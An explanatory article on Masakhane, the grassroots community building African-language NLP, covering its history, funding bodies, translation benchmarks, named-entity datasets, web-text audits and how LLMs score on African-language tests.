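# Masakhane: grassroots natural language processing for African languages

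## What is Masakhane, and how did it grow from volunteers into a funder?

Masakhane is a research community in which speakers of African languages build software, datasets and tests for those languages. It began in 2019, and its name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu. The community works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, such as translation and speech recognition. Most members are volunteers who meet online. Two formal bodies have formed alongside them. The community runs funded projects through the Masakhane Research Foundation, and the Masakhane African Languages Hub (the Hub) gives grants for African language data, models and applications.

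Modern NLP systems learn from examples, so how well they handle a language depends heavily on how much of its text and speech exists in digital form. A translation system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of such models at billions to trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers compare systems by running them on a benchmark, a fixed test set with a fixed scoring method.

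A language is low-resourced if it has little digital text, speech or annotated data, however many people speak it. In May 2020, Wikipedia had 1,487 articles in Igbo, which had about 27 million speakers, and none in Luo, which had 4.2 million speakers, compared with more than six million articles in English. These figures come from *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (∀, Nekoto and colleagues, 2020), one of the community's two founding papers. The ∀ in the author list is the logical symbol for "for all" and stands for the whole community.

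### The gap the founders saw

Africa had 2,144 living languages in 2019, about 30% of the world's total, but only five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the main NLP conferences were African, or 0.19%. *Masakhane* (∀, Orife and colleagues, 2020), the community's first paper, dates this much-repeated count to 2019, whereas ∀, Nekoto and colleagues date it to 2018. 2018 is very probably right, because both papers cite the same blog post by Andrew Caines, which appeared in October 2019, before that year's conferences had ended.

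∀, Orife and colleagues blamed several problems. Because few people expected African languages to become a main means of public communication, few funders paid for work on them. Existing resources were in closed journals, unindexed local conferences or private collections, where other researchers could not find or build on them. Visa refusals and expensive flights kept African researchers away from conferences and from one another. The languages also posed technical difficulties. Many use tone to mark words or grammar, many speakers switch between languages within a conversation, and methods that work for English do not reliably work for African languages.

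The second paper went further, and its argument explains much of how the community works. Machine learning researchers use "low-resourced" to mean short of data. ∀, Nekoto and colleagues treated that shortage as a symptom of social conditions. Colonial governments imprisoned authors for writing novels in their own languages, which left fewer books. Poor access to universities left fewer doctoral students, and so fewer people to do the research. If that is right, a better algorithm from abroad will not make up for the shortage, because the field also lacks people who know the languages and can take part in the work.

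The gap in attention persisted for years after Masakhane was founded. Wang, Ajibola and colleagues (2025), in *The African Languages Lab*, searched Google Scholar for work from 2020 to 2024 on LLMs in many languages. They found about 20 papers on the ten leading global languages for each paper on the ten leading African languages.

### Abbott, Martinus and the Indaba

Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus, two South Africans, started Masakhane. They had already trained models to translate English into five of South Africa's eleven official languages, including isiZulu and Setswana, and had presented the results at the 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society. In early 2020, they told Slator, a language-industry trade publication, that they wanted to translate the internet into African languages and back.

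Masakhane began at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine learning school that brings together students and researchers from across Africa. (Microsoft's *Deep Learning Indaba 2018* defines "indaba" as a gathering.) According to Slator, the theme of the 2018 Indaba inspired Abbott and Martinus, which may be why some later sources, such as *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), date the founding to 2018. ∀, Orife and colleagues place it at the 2019 Indaba. Their paper is better evidence because Abbott and Martinus co-wrote it and it came out within months of the event.

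The project soon had organisers in several countries. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, had co-founded the Indaba. He co-wrote both 2020 papers and later co-founded the Masakhane Research Foundation. Kathleen Siminyu, who worked at the Kenyan company Africa's Talking in 2018, was one of the project's chief investigators by early 2020. Julia Kreutzer, then a doctoral student in Germany, had helped write the beginner-friendly translation toolkit that the community adopted. The affiliations on the second paper include universities in Kano, Akure and Johannesburg, as well as South Africa's parliament and a dental college in Enugu, Nigeria. Abbott and Marivate still publish together, and with Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026) they produced AfriScience-MT, a parallel corpus of scientific writing in six African languages.

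### From 60 people to 3,000

Slator counted over 60 participants in 15 countries in early 2020. By 14 February, the community had 144, from 17 African countries, the United States and Germany. Later that year it had more than 400, from at least 20 countries. *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) put membership at over 1,000, and *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) at over 2,000. The latest figure, from Wang and colleagues in October 2025, is more than 3,000 members on Slack, the chat service where most of the community's discussion takes place. Papers often repeat counts that are already old when they appear, so the last two figures don't reliably show how fast the community grew.

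Not everyone who joined Masakhane's Slack became an active researcher. By February 2020, 25 of the 144 participants had published translation results. Later that year, when membership had passed 400, 33 people had contributed translation benchmarks. The first paper already listed help for inactive users among its plans. But in a voluntary survey, 86.5% of respondents said the community had helped them to find mentors or collaborators. The survey apparently drew 37 answers, probably from the keener members, so the figure would amount to 32 people.

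*The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen and colleagues, 2025) covers about 2,200 papers on NLP for African languages, written by some 4,900 authors between 2005 and 2025. Output rose steadily at first and then sharply after 2019, which the paper links to grassroots communities such as Masakhane. It also points to the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, and to multilingual models that researchers could adapt with little data. One of the paper's authors works for Masakhane. The search terms also included the names of communities, which could exaggerate the rise by adding papers only from after those communities began, though most such papers probably mention an African language or country and would have been found anyway. Masakhane's own contribution is clearer in the yearly AfricaNLP workshops, which it has helped to organise at leading AI conferences since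 2020 and which gave many of its members a first place to publish.

### How the volunteers run things

Anyone who accepts the code of conduct can join. The community requires no degree or programming experience, because few people in sub-Saharan Africa get to university. On its website, Masakhane invites newcomers to find or create data, train models, judge their output, mentor others, or record the community's story. Members hold weekly video meetings and reading groups, talk on Slack, and publish their code and results on GitHub. They post meeting notes publicly so that someone who misses a month can catch up.

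Members also vote on the agendas of meetings and reading groups. ∀, Nekoto and colleagues saw this as the way to base research questions on the needs of speakers rather than the interests of outside institutions. They described the whole method as participatory research, in which the people affected help choose the questions, make the data and judge the results. The weakest form is crowdsourcing, where a company or university pays or persuades many people to supply data. The community aims for the strongest form, in which people without formal training take part in everything from defining the problem to interpreting the results. Nobody has a fixed role. Someone who joins hoping to translate school material into their own language may, with tutorials and a mentor, end up training the model. Foreign researchers can join too, and in 2020 they often taught the technical side and learned about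 the languages and their speakers in return. The translation systems built this way were the first test of the method.

The authorship rules follow from the same idea. In most of computer science the first author gets most of the credit, so people compete for the place. The first paper lists ∀ first, followed by the 25 named authors in random order, a choice made, according to a footnote, "in rebellion against the status attributed to author order". Martinus comes sixth and Abbott eighth. The second paper keeps the ∀ but lists people in reverse alphabetical order of first name, from Wilhelmina Nekoto to Abdallah Bashir. This practice puts the people it is meant to honour at a disadvantage with hiring committees that look for first-author papers. Citations do matter to members. A Masakhane representative told Linåker and colleagues that open work helps academic careers because other researchers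 can use and cite it.

The community is stricter with outsiders. On its website, it rejects "parachute research", in which scientists from richer countries arrive with a finished plan, collect what they need and leave. It tells laboratories that members are researchers and "not just annotators or translators", and offers to help set up internships and fellowships instead. Companies may advertise jobs on Slack, and African-led start-ups may pitch at the weekly meeting. The community also asks that Africans keep ultimate ownership of data about their communities while sharing research openly, two aims that later conflicted in the dispute over data licences.

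Masakhane eventually hired a community manager to look after mentoring and communication because volunteers move on, its representative told Linåker and colleagues. Masakhane also received outside support early. A 2020 grant from Google Cloud let members train models for the languages with larger datasets.

### The Foundation and the Hub

Donors cannot easily sign contracts with a mailing list, so the Masakhane Research Foundation handles funded projects for the community, under a board that Siminyu chairs. Tajuddeen Gwadabe, its former research programme manager, ran projects with money from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in under-represented languages and regions, and from GIZ, the German development agency. Over his career he has managed more than $1 million in research funding, which is modest for AI but enough to pay people for work that volunteers had done unpaid.

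The Masakhane African Languages Hub is a much bigger undertaking. The Foundation anchors it, according to the Hub's website, and Chenai Chair directs it. She came from the Mozilla Foundation, where she led the Common Voice programme for East African languages, which collects recorded speech. Gwadabe now oversees the Hub's flagship projects. Other staff manage grants, accounts and compliance with donors' conditions, work that the Slack community of 2020 did not need.

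Over five years the Hub plans to pay for datasets, for models such as speech recognition and text-to-speech, and for uses in health care, education, farming, climate and government services. It aims to "empower one billion Africans by 2029" in more than 50 languages. *From Data to Impact*, by Gwadabe and Taban, estimates that nearly one billion people speak the roughly 50 largest languages in Africa, so the Hub's figure looks like a count of everyone who speaks the chosen languages rather than of users. The main target also leaves out some 2,000 smaller languages.

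The Hub aims to collect 500 hours of recorded speech for each of 50 languages, or 25,000 hours in all, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*. Wang and colleagues assembled 12,628 hours across 40 African languages, but most of that was in Kinyarwanda, Arabic, Luganda and Swahili. Many of the other languages had less than 100 hours, so reaching 500 for every language would often mean starting almost from nothing.

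The Hub reaches these targets mainly by paying others. A pilot round in 2025 drew 93 applications from 22 countries. In January 2026 the Hub invited African non-profits, social enterprises and research institutions to apply for a larger round, as HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* reported. This round covered speech data for 18 languages, combined image, text and speech data for 40, and studies of how AI performs in everyday African settings. The money came from four funders based outside Africa: Google.org (Google's charitable arm), the Gates Foundation, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, and Canada's International Development Research Centre.

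### LINGUA Africa

The third round, LINGUA Africa, opened in May 2026 with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab as partners. Applicants could ask for cash and computing power, or for computing power alone, with grants of up to $250,000. The Masakhane African Languages Hub received over 800 applications. They came from 64 countries, with 85% from Africa, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). The partners chose 26 and announced them in August at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos. The grants would total at most $6.5 million.

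Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the winning projects, which cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages used by over 500 million people in 47 African countries. Five projects include Kiswahili. Another, by the Kenyan organisation Ushahidi, includes Tjwao and Doma, languages that commercial developers have had little reason to work on. Arusha Technical College is building an open resource for Tanzanian Sign Language. HausaNLP, a Nigerian research group, is adapting speech models to four dialects of Hausa so that people from Sokoto can use them without speaking like people from Kano.

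Ten of the 26 titles mention health or medicine. This matches a concern that Chair (2026) raised in April in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, that a system that gives sound medical guidance in English may give weaker or misleading guidance in an African language, which would make poor accuracy a safety issue.

Twenty-one of LINGUA Africa's winners are in Africa, including five in Kenya. The remaining five are in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates. Some of the winners in Africa are international bodies, such as the World Health Organization, which entered from Kenya. The fund therefore supported groups beyond Masakhane's own volunteers, including some from outside Africa.

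The Hub describes itself as the leader of the initiative, while Microsoft presents it as a joint launch by four partners and thanks the other three for their help "throughout the evaluation and selection process". So the Hub's donors helped choose who got the grants, whereas the volunteers still vote on the agenda of their meetings.

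## How did speakers build translation systems, and how good were they?

Masakhane's members started with machine translation, and by November 2020 they had published 46 trained systems. Many scored well, but when speakers of nine of the languages read the output, most of the systems were much weaker on everyday text than expected from their scores.

### The people a translation system needs

∀, Nekoto and colleagues began by listing the people translation research depends on. Content creators write or record material in one language, and translators put it into another. Curators choose and check the texts for a dataset. Language technologists train the systems. Evaluators judge the output and tell the technologists what needs fixing. Without a public that wants the translations, there is little reason for any of them to do the work.

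English and French have all these people, and each group's work helps the others, because more text makes for better systems, which lead to more translation and more text. Most African languages lack several of these groups. Writers without a suitable keyboard put little online, and speakers who find nothing to read online have less reason to ask for more. Curators who cannot read a language miss misspellings and mismatched sentence pairs, and evaluators who cannot read it have to trust automatic scores. The paper criticises a 2019 project on Nepali, Sinhala and other languages because its curators and evaluators did not understand the languages.

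The proposed remedy was for speakers to fill these roles themselves, with training from people who already had the skills. In practice, the 2020 project fell between crowdsourcing and full participation. Members chose the languages, trained the models and judged the results. But most of them used a corpus that others had created for missionary purposes and a ready-made notebook (a document that mixes instructions with code) in which many technical choices were already set.

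### From a shared notebook to 46 benchmarks

A new member first checked whether JW300 covered their language. Agić and Vulić collected this parallel corpus of more than 300 languages in 2019 from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. It contains lifestyle and opinion columns as well as religious texts. It paired English with 101 African languages and was the largest such corpus for most of them, though its copyright later became a problem.

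The member then opened the notebook in Google Colab, a service that provides free use of a graphics processor (GPU) for a few hours. The code downloaded the sentence pairs and split rare words into common fragments, so that the model could handle words that had not appeared in its training data. It then trained a small transformer with JoeyNMT, the toolkit that Kreutzer had helped to write. For each English sentence, the model predicted the translation fragment by fragment, and the training code adjusted the model's parameters to make the human translation more likely.

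∀, Orife and colleagues explained that the organisers set aside one list of English test sentences for all languages. With separate lists, a sentence from the Igbo test might have turned up in the Yoruba training data, and a later model trained on both languages could have scored well because it had been trained on the same sentence with its Yoruba translation. The organisers picked the sentences that occurred in the most languages, which favoured common phrases and probably made the test easier.

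Members submitted their results through GitHub. Masakhane asked for the notebook, the test sentences, the trained model and the scores, and the notebook had to run on someone else's account with public data. Anyone could therefore repeat the work or build on it.

In February 2020 the community had 30 results for 28 languages. In November it had 46 benchmarks, of which 41 were for systems that translated from English, two from French and three into English. The 41 systems from English covered 33 African languages, according to the second paper's table of results, because eight languages had two systems each. The paper's text incorrectly gives the number of languages as 39. More than a dozen of the 33 belonged to the lowest class in a standard ranking of languages by their digital resources.

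### What BLEU measures

Translation researchers usually score a system with BLEU, which compares its output with a human translation, the reference. For runs of one, two, three and four words, BLEU takes the share of runs in the output that also occur in the reference. It then combines the four shares:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ is the share of word pairs that match, and so on. BP, a penalty for short output, equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and less than 1 otherwise.

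If the reference is "the clinic opens at eight" and the system produces "the clinic opens at nine", four of five words match, as do three of four pairs, two of three triples and one of two four-word sequences. The BLEU score is 67, which is very high, but a patient who relied on the translation would arrive an hour late. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which reduces the effect of unusual sentences, but BLEU still measures shared wording rather than meaning.

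BLEU can also be too harsh. Yoruba uses marks on letters for tone and for some vowels, and BLEU counts a word without its marks as wrong. *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (Adelani, Ruiter and colleagues, 2021) introduced MENYO-20k, a corpus of Yoruba and English text from several subject areas. David Adelani, a Masakhane member, gives the results in his thesis, *Natural language processing for African languages*. Translating from English into Yoruba, Google's system scored 3.7 BLEU and the researchers' system 12.0. Google's system had left out many of the marks. But when four native speakers rated 100 translations from each system for meaning, on a scale of 1 to 5, Google's averaged 3.69 and the researchers' 3.58, too close to say which was better. The speakers found Google's Yoruba less fluent, but they could understand it.

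### What the speakers found

For the 2020 evaluation, ∀, Nekoto and colleagues used post-editing, in which a speaker corrects the machine's translation until it is acceptable and the corrected version becomes the reference. They preferred this to ratings because ratings need expensive calibration, while corrections show what went wrong and produce a usable translation.

Eleven volunteers, often with help from family or friends, corrected 707 translations in ten days, though the sentence counts in the paper's table add up to 747. The translations were from English into Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Luo, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba, Fon and Dendi. The English text came from TED talks and a COVID-19 survey of 39 questions and statements, both very different from the religious text that the models had mostly been trained on. The Igbo evaluators had to type accented letters without a proper keyboard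 and decide whether to borrow the word "data".

These are the BLEU scores for translation from English. The JW300 column uses existing translations as references, and the last two columns use the speakers' corrections. Two people corrected the Hausa survey, so it has two scores.

| Language | Training pairs | JW300 | COVID-19 survey | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.30 | 0.27 | – |
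| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.29 | 3.03 | 9.76 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.07 | 15.43 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.33 | – | 7.90 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.11 | 26.96 / 26.56 | 20.42 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.85 | 11.94 | 33.74 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.62 | 85.92 | 49.22 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.84 | 31.31 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.94 | – | 60.47 |

Systems for six languages scored lower outside JW300, some far lower. Igbo fell from 34.85 to 11.94 on the survey, and Luo from 34.33 to 7.90 on the talks. The Dendi system, trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs, got almost nothing right on the survey. Yoruba rose from 38.62 to 85.92. The paper concludes that JW300 scores overstate quality for every language except Yoruba, but Swahili and Shona also scored higher outside JW300.

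The columns are not strictly comparable, because the JW300 translators never saw the system's output, whereas the post-editors started from it. Editors leave an acceptable sentence alone even if they would have worded it quite differently themselves, so the output and the reference share more words, which tends to raise scores. The falls are therefore more believable than the rises, because they happened despite this advantage. The Luo editor made more changes than there were words, so very little of the machine's wording can have survived to raise the score. The Yoruba editor changed only about one word in eleven on the survey.

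Most languages also had just one annotator, and some had very few sentences (30 for Luo). The two people who corrected the Hausa survey agreed only moderately on which sentences were bad, with a correlation of 0.56, though their average scores were nearly identical. A strict Igbo editor and a lenient Yoruba one could account for part of the gap between those languages. The paper attributes the gap to dialect, because the Igbo training text mixed several and the evaluator had to choose one. But dialect should have lowered the TED score too, and that score hardly fell, so the survey's medical vocabulary or a difference between editors probably mattered as well.

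MENYO-20k can be used to check the 2020 Yoruba scores because its reference translations are not corrected machine output. *Natural language processing for African languages* reports that a model trained only on JW300 scores 7.5 on the full test set of 6,633 sentences and 9.8 on the TED talks. The 2020 evaluation gave 49.22 on TED talks. The models and sentences were not the same, but that seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, so the 2020 Yoruba scores were very probably inflated.

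The exercise was still useful, because the corrected survey was ready for use in the pandemic and the talks gained translations in languages that had none. Masakhane warned on GitHub that none of the models was fit for production use and that models trained on JW300 could not handle non-religious text.

### What a few thousand news sentences added

The next step was to train on text that wasn't religious, such as news. But news about Africa appears almost entirely in English, French or Arabic, so there was little African-language news to collect. *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!* (Adelani, Alabi and colleagues, 2022) presented MAFAND-MT, a Masakhane corpus of translated news in 16 African languages. For 11 of them, native speakers chose articles from local news sites, professional translators spent one to four months translating them, and native speakers checked the translations.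 The other five already had translated news. Training sets ranged from 2,026 sentences in Éwé to 6,998 in Igbo, except for Swahili, which had 30,782.

A few thousand sentences are rarely enough to train a good translation model from scratch, so the researchers fine-tuned existing models, which means they took models already trained on a lot of other text and trained them a little further on new data. They tried mT5, ByT5, mBART50 and M2M-100, all multilingual models from Google or Meta. M2M-100 did best, probably because it alone had already learned to translate. The team also gave the other three extra training on text in 17 African languages and in English, French and Arabic. On average, this clearly helped mT5 and slightly helped ByT5, but didn't help mBART50.

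Fine-tuning produced large gains for some languages. It raised M2M-100's BLEU score for translating English news from 0.4 to 16.0 in Hausa, from 2.8 to 24.7 in Igbo, and from 1.1 to 24.7 in Setswana. The fine-tuned model scored 22.7 translating from French into Bambara, which was not in its original training data. These scores are more trustworthy than the 2020 scores from post-editing, because the reference translations were not corrections of the system's own output.

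Other languages gained much less. Nine of the 16 stayed below 15 BLEU when translating from English or French. Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon with about a million speakers, scored 2.9 and Mossi only 1.0, so their translations were probably useless. A few thousand sentences, more than 2,000 for each language, helped Setswana much more than Mossi.

MAFAND-MT also confirmed the volunteers' 2020 finding that models trained on religious text translate other kinds of text poorly. Adelani, Alabi and colleagues trained models only on religious text and tested them on both religious text and news. Scores were lower on news for every language, by amounts ranging from 59% for Nigerian Pidgin to 95.5% for Ghomálá'. One such model translated a Luganda sentence about the first full novel as "a full scroll of the first in all the earth". When news was added to the training data, the translation said "book"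 instead of "scroll".

For Bambara, Igbo and Swahili, fine-tuning M2M-100 on 2,500 news sentences was enough to beat a model trained from scratch on the news text and a much larger religious corpus. Religious text still helped M2M-100, whose average score for translation from English and French was 15.4 BLEU after training on news alone and 16.7 after training on both kinds of text and then on news again.

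Adelani's thesis extends the corpus to 21 languages. The 2020 study had lacked a common benchmark. WMT's *Shared Task*, part of the field's main annual translation competition, introduced one for 24 African languages in 2022.

### Did participation make the difference?

∀, Nekoto and colleagues described their project as an experiment to test the hypothesis that participatory research can help translation for low-resourced languages. They judged it by the number and variety of participants, languages and results. They had no comparison group, such as a conventional laboratory working on the same languages with the same resources, so the experiment shows that the method can work, but not that it works better than another.

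The 46 benchmarks are weak evidence that participation was needed. JW300 and JoeyNMT had just become available, and the processors were free to use. A single laboratory could have run the same notebook on all 101 African languages in JW300 without consulting a speaker of any of them.

But such a laboratory might well have published Dendi's score of 22.30 without learning that the system failed on an ordinary questionnaire. The case for participation is much stronger where the work needed someone who knew the language or the place. A translator in South Africa's parliament helped the community get parliamentary texts that were public but buried in internal tools. In Namibia, a member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. Nigerian members were translating their own stories and undergraduate theses into Yoruba and Igbo. An outside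 team would have struggled to find this material or to get people to produce it.

MAFAND-MT is harder to credit to participation because it also had money for professional translators. A company with the same budget could also have commissioned news translations, though it would still have needed people who could check them.

A wider effect on research is harder still to prove. Ranathunga, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, counted Google Scholar search results and found that work on Swahili and Hausa grew steeply after 2018, which they linked to Masakhane's start. But the community began only in 2019, and new datasets and free software appeared in the same years. They also found a correlation of 0.88 between the number of datasets for a language and the amount of translation research on it. Masakhane may have contributed by making datasets,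 but the timing alone cannot show how much.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, used Masakhane's translation project as a case study of what participation can and cannot do. They point out that its benefits, such as confidence, new skills and contacts, often come slowly and are hard to measure or trace to a cause, so a simple count of costs and benefits may undervalue a project like this one. That is a fair point, but the difficulty of measuring these benefits also makes it hard to tell a good participatory project from a bad one.

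Birhane and her co-authors worry more about co-optation, in which a company takes over the results for its own ends. They distinguish projects that use participants to improve a system, usually through small fixed tasks, from projects in which a community sets the questions and can drop the idea altogether. Masakhane is close to the second kind because its members set their own agenda. But they also produce datasets and tests, which companies need to improve their products. Companies with more data and computing power could take most of the profit and become the "legitimate arbiters of African languages". Birhane did the research as an intern at DeepMind, and her six co-authors worked there or at Google.

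Birhane and colleagues add that participation always leaves someone out, usually people with little literacy, free time or useful contacts. This applies to Masakhane even though it asks for no qualifications, because members need an internet connection and spare time, and most respondents to the 2020 survey were undergraduates. Members can judge whether an Igbo translation is good, but they have no mandate to decide what 27 million Igbo speakers need. Birhane and colleagues rightly say that participation is no substitute for democratic government.

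Masakhane volunteers learned to train models and were credited by name for the benchmarks, and more than ten of them later published workshop papers. The MAFAND-MT project paid everyone who worked on its corpus. Adelani, Alabi and colleagues argue that if 2,000 sentences are enough to adapt a model, speakers depend less on which languages big companies choose to support. That is partly true, but the best model in their tests came from Meta, and Meta or any other company could fine-tune a larger one on the same public data.

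So the community can make sure that its members learn, get credit and sometimes get paid, but not that speakers gain most from what they share. Māori speakers in New Zealand, another case in *Power to the People?*, dealt with that risk by not sharing their recordings with companies. They had recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018.

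## What do Masakhane's datasets show about large language models?

Masakhane members also label texts and translate exam questions, which developers use to train and test models. On the main tests of 2024 to 2026, every LLM scored lower on average in African languages than in English. LLMs also cost more to run in these languages, and most of the filters meant to catch harmful answers work less well in them.

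### How speakers label names

A named entity is a word or phrase that names a particular thing, such as a person or a town. Search tools, spell-checkers and voice assistants need to recognise names. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) labels four kinds of entity in news written in ten African languages: people, places, organisations, and dates or times. In its example, "The Emir of Kano turbaned Zhang who has spent 18 years in Nigeria", Zhang is labelled as a person, Kano and Nigeria as places, and "18 years" as a date.

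Translations of that sentence show why software built for English works poorly on these languages. The ten translations spell "Nigeria" six ways. Wolof and Yoruba put accents on "Kano", and Amharic script has no capital letters to mark a name. Igbo, Wolof and Yoruba write 18 in words.

Between two and six speakers labelled the text for each language, following a shared guide. They worked unpaid, but all of them became authors of the paper. Luo had the fewest sentences, 921, and Igbo the most, 3,190. To check the labels, the team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

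κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often the annotators agreed, and Pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Kappa corrects for chance because most words are not names, so even careless annotators agree on most of them. If annotators agree 95% of the time and would agree 80% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.75.

Agreement between annotators on whole entities, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.96 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators had discussed their disagreements in workshops, so these scores don't measure how well they agreed when working alone. In the second version of the dataset, kappa for Nigerian Pidgin was 0.65 before such a discussion and 0.97 after it. The discussions probably made the labels more consistent, but the published scores make the task look easier than it was.

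*MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to 20 languages, including several from Southern Africa, a region the first version had left out. This time the Lacuna Fund supported the project, and annotators earned $10 an hour for labelling about 200 sentences an hour. For 11 languages without enough news of their own, they labelled the translated news in MAFAND-MT. Software then flagged likely mistakes for review, but this last check was voluntary, and only ten language teams finished it.

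Masakhane has helped make other labelled datasets. MasakhaPOS marks each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. MasakhaNEWS sorts news articles by topic. AfriSenti labels tweets by the feeling they express.

### Is English the best language to train on?

Most African languages have no labelled data for most tasks, so researchers often train a model on one language and use it on another. They usually train on English because it has the most data. For *MasakhaNER 2.0*, Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model on each of 42 languages in turn and tested it on the 20 in their dataset. They scored it from 0 to 100 using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of real names it finds).

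| Tested on | Best training language | F1 from best language | F1 from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | isiZulu | 83.7 | 24.5 |
| isiZulu | isiXhosa | 82.1 | 44.7 |
| Shona | isiZulu | 77.5 | 37.1 |
| Yoruba | Hausa | 50.3 | 40.4 |
| Swahili | German | 88.7 | 87.9 |
| Average of all 20 | – | 71.3 | 56.9 |

The largest gains were in isiXhosa, isiZulu and Shona. These languages put the capital letter of a name after a prefix, as in "isiZulu", which probably caused errors in a model that had learned from English that names start with a capital. But African languages were not always the best training languages. German worked best for Swahili and Setswana, and Ghomálá' was the worst of all 42.

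The average gain of 14 points is also more than a developer could expect, because the researchers picked the best training language for each target language after seeing the test results. They tried a tool that predicts a good training language from features such as distance and shared names. Training on its first choices gave an average score of 64.2, only seven points better than training on English. For Shona, the tool chose Swahili, which scored 32.4, worse than English.

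Paying speakers to label sentences may be simpler. With 500 labelled sentences in the target language, a model scored over 75 on average. One annotator could label that many in two and a half hours, for $25 at the project's rate.

### What was in the web text

LLMs learn mostly from web text, which software collects and sorts by language. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues checked how much of this text was usable. Many of the team were Masakhane members, including Kreutzer, who was by then at Google. They recruited 51 volunteers to read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 samples. Each sample covered one language in one of five large public collections. The volunteers marked lines as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all.

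In 87 of the 205 samples, less than half the text was usable, and 15 samples had no usable text. Some of the worst were in African languages, including Bambara, Lingala, Luganda, Setswana, Somali and Wolof. Much of the text labelled as Shona in mC4, the collection used to train Google's mT5 model, was Kinyarwanda. In JW300, the text labelled as Zambian Sign Language was English paired with copies of itself.

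The team deliberately included the smallest languages in each collection, so 87 out of 205 is not an estimate for the web as a whole. Including them also exposed poor text quality in smaller languages, which averages had hidden. About 93% of mC4 looks usable if every sentence counts equally, but the average across languages is only 72%, because a few big languages with clean text supply most of the sentences.

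People who didn't know the language could still find the worst problems. On a group of samples from one collection, they agreed with speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was usable, though less often on what was wrong with it. So the builders of these collections could have caught many of the failures by reading a hundred lines, even without a community like Masakhane.

Cleaning the text afterwards was harder. A better language filter raised the usable share of one Lingala sample from 8% to 80%, but it also threw away half of the good sentences. Newer collections such as FineWeb2 (2025) adapt the cleaning to each language, but cleaning can't add missing text. African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2's documents, compared with 13.3% for Russian, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026).

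### How LLMs did on the tests

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) was meant to go beyond the fairly narrow task of labelling names and test reasoning and knowledge. Thirteen of its 27 authors list Masakhane as an affiliation. Professional translators put parts of three English tests into up to 17 African languages, and the team used existing translations for a few languages. In AfriXNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. AfriMMLU has multiple-choice questions in five subjects, including geography and international law. AfriMGSM has school maths problems.

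The team tested 16 LLMs. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with an average of 59.0 across the African languages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.3, compared with 82.6 in English. Gemma 2 27B, the best model with openly available weights, averaged 37.1, compared with 76.3 in English.

When software translated the questions into English first, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 34.0 to 46.5, which suggests that many of its errors came from poor comprehension of the African languages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 58.3 to 49.1, probably because it already handled those languages well enough that translation errors outweighed the benefit of using English. A much smaller model, adapted to African languages and trained on English examples of the AfriXNLI task, scored 65.7 on that task, ahead of Gemini's 59.4.

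Adelani and Jessica Ojo, another Masakhane member, also worked on AfroBench, a larger collection of tests. Its short version, AfroBench-Lite, covers seven tasks in 14 African languages: working out what a user wants, sorting texts by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, knowledge, maths and translation. In October 2026 Azime and colleagues, all four of whom list Masakhane as an affiliation, published these averages:

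| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugha-Llama 8B | 31.3 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 39.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama 4 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.6 | 66.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

(The readiness report gives Gemini's English average as 79.7, but its seven task scores average 81.6.)

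Every model did better on average in English than in African languages, but a small gap can be the result of poor English scores. Lugha-Llama has the smallest gap because it did badly in English too. Llama 4 scored 11.2 on the English knowledge questions, where guessing among four answers would earn about 25, and 25.0 on English reading comprehension, where the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 93.7. The scoring software probably failed to recognise many of Llama 4's answers, so its gap is unreliable. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 also had oddly low scores on English reading, which may make their gaps look smaller than they were.

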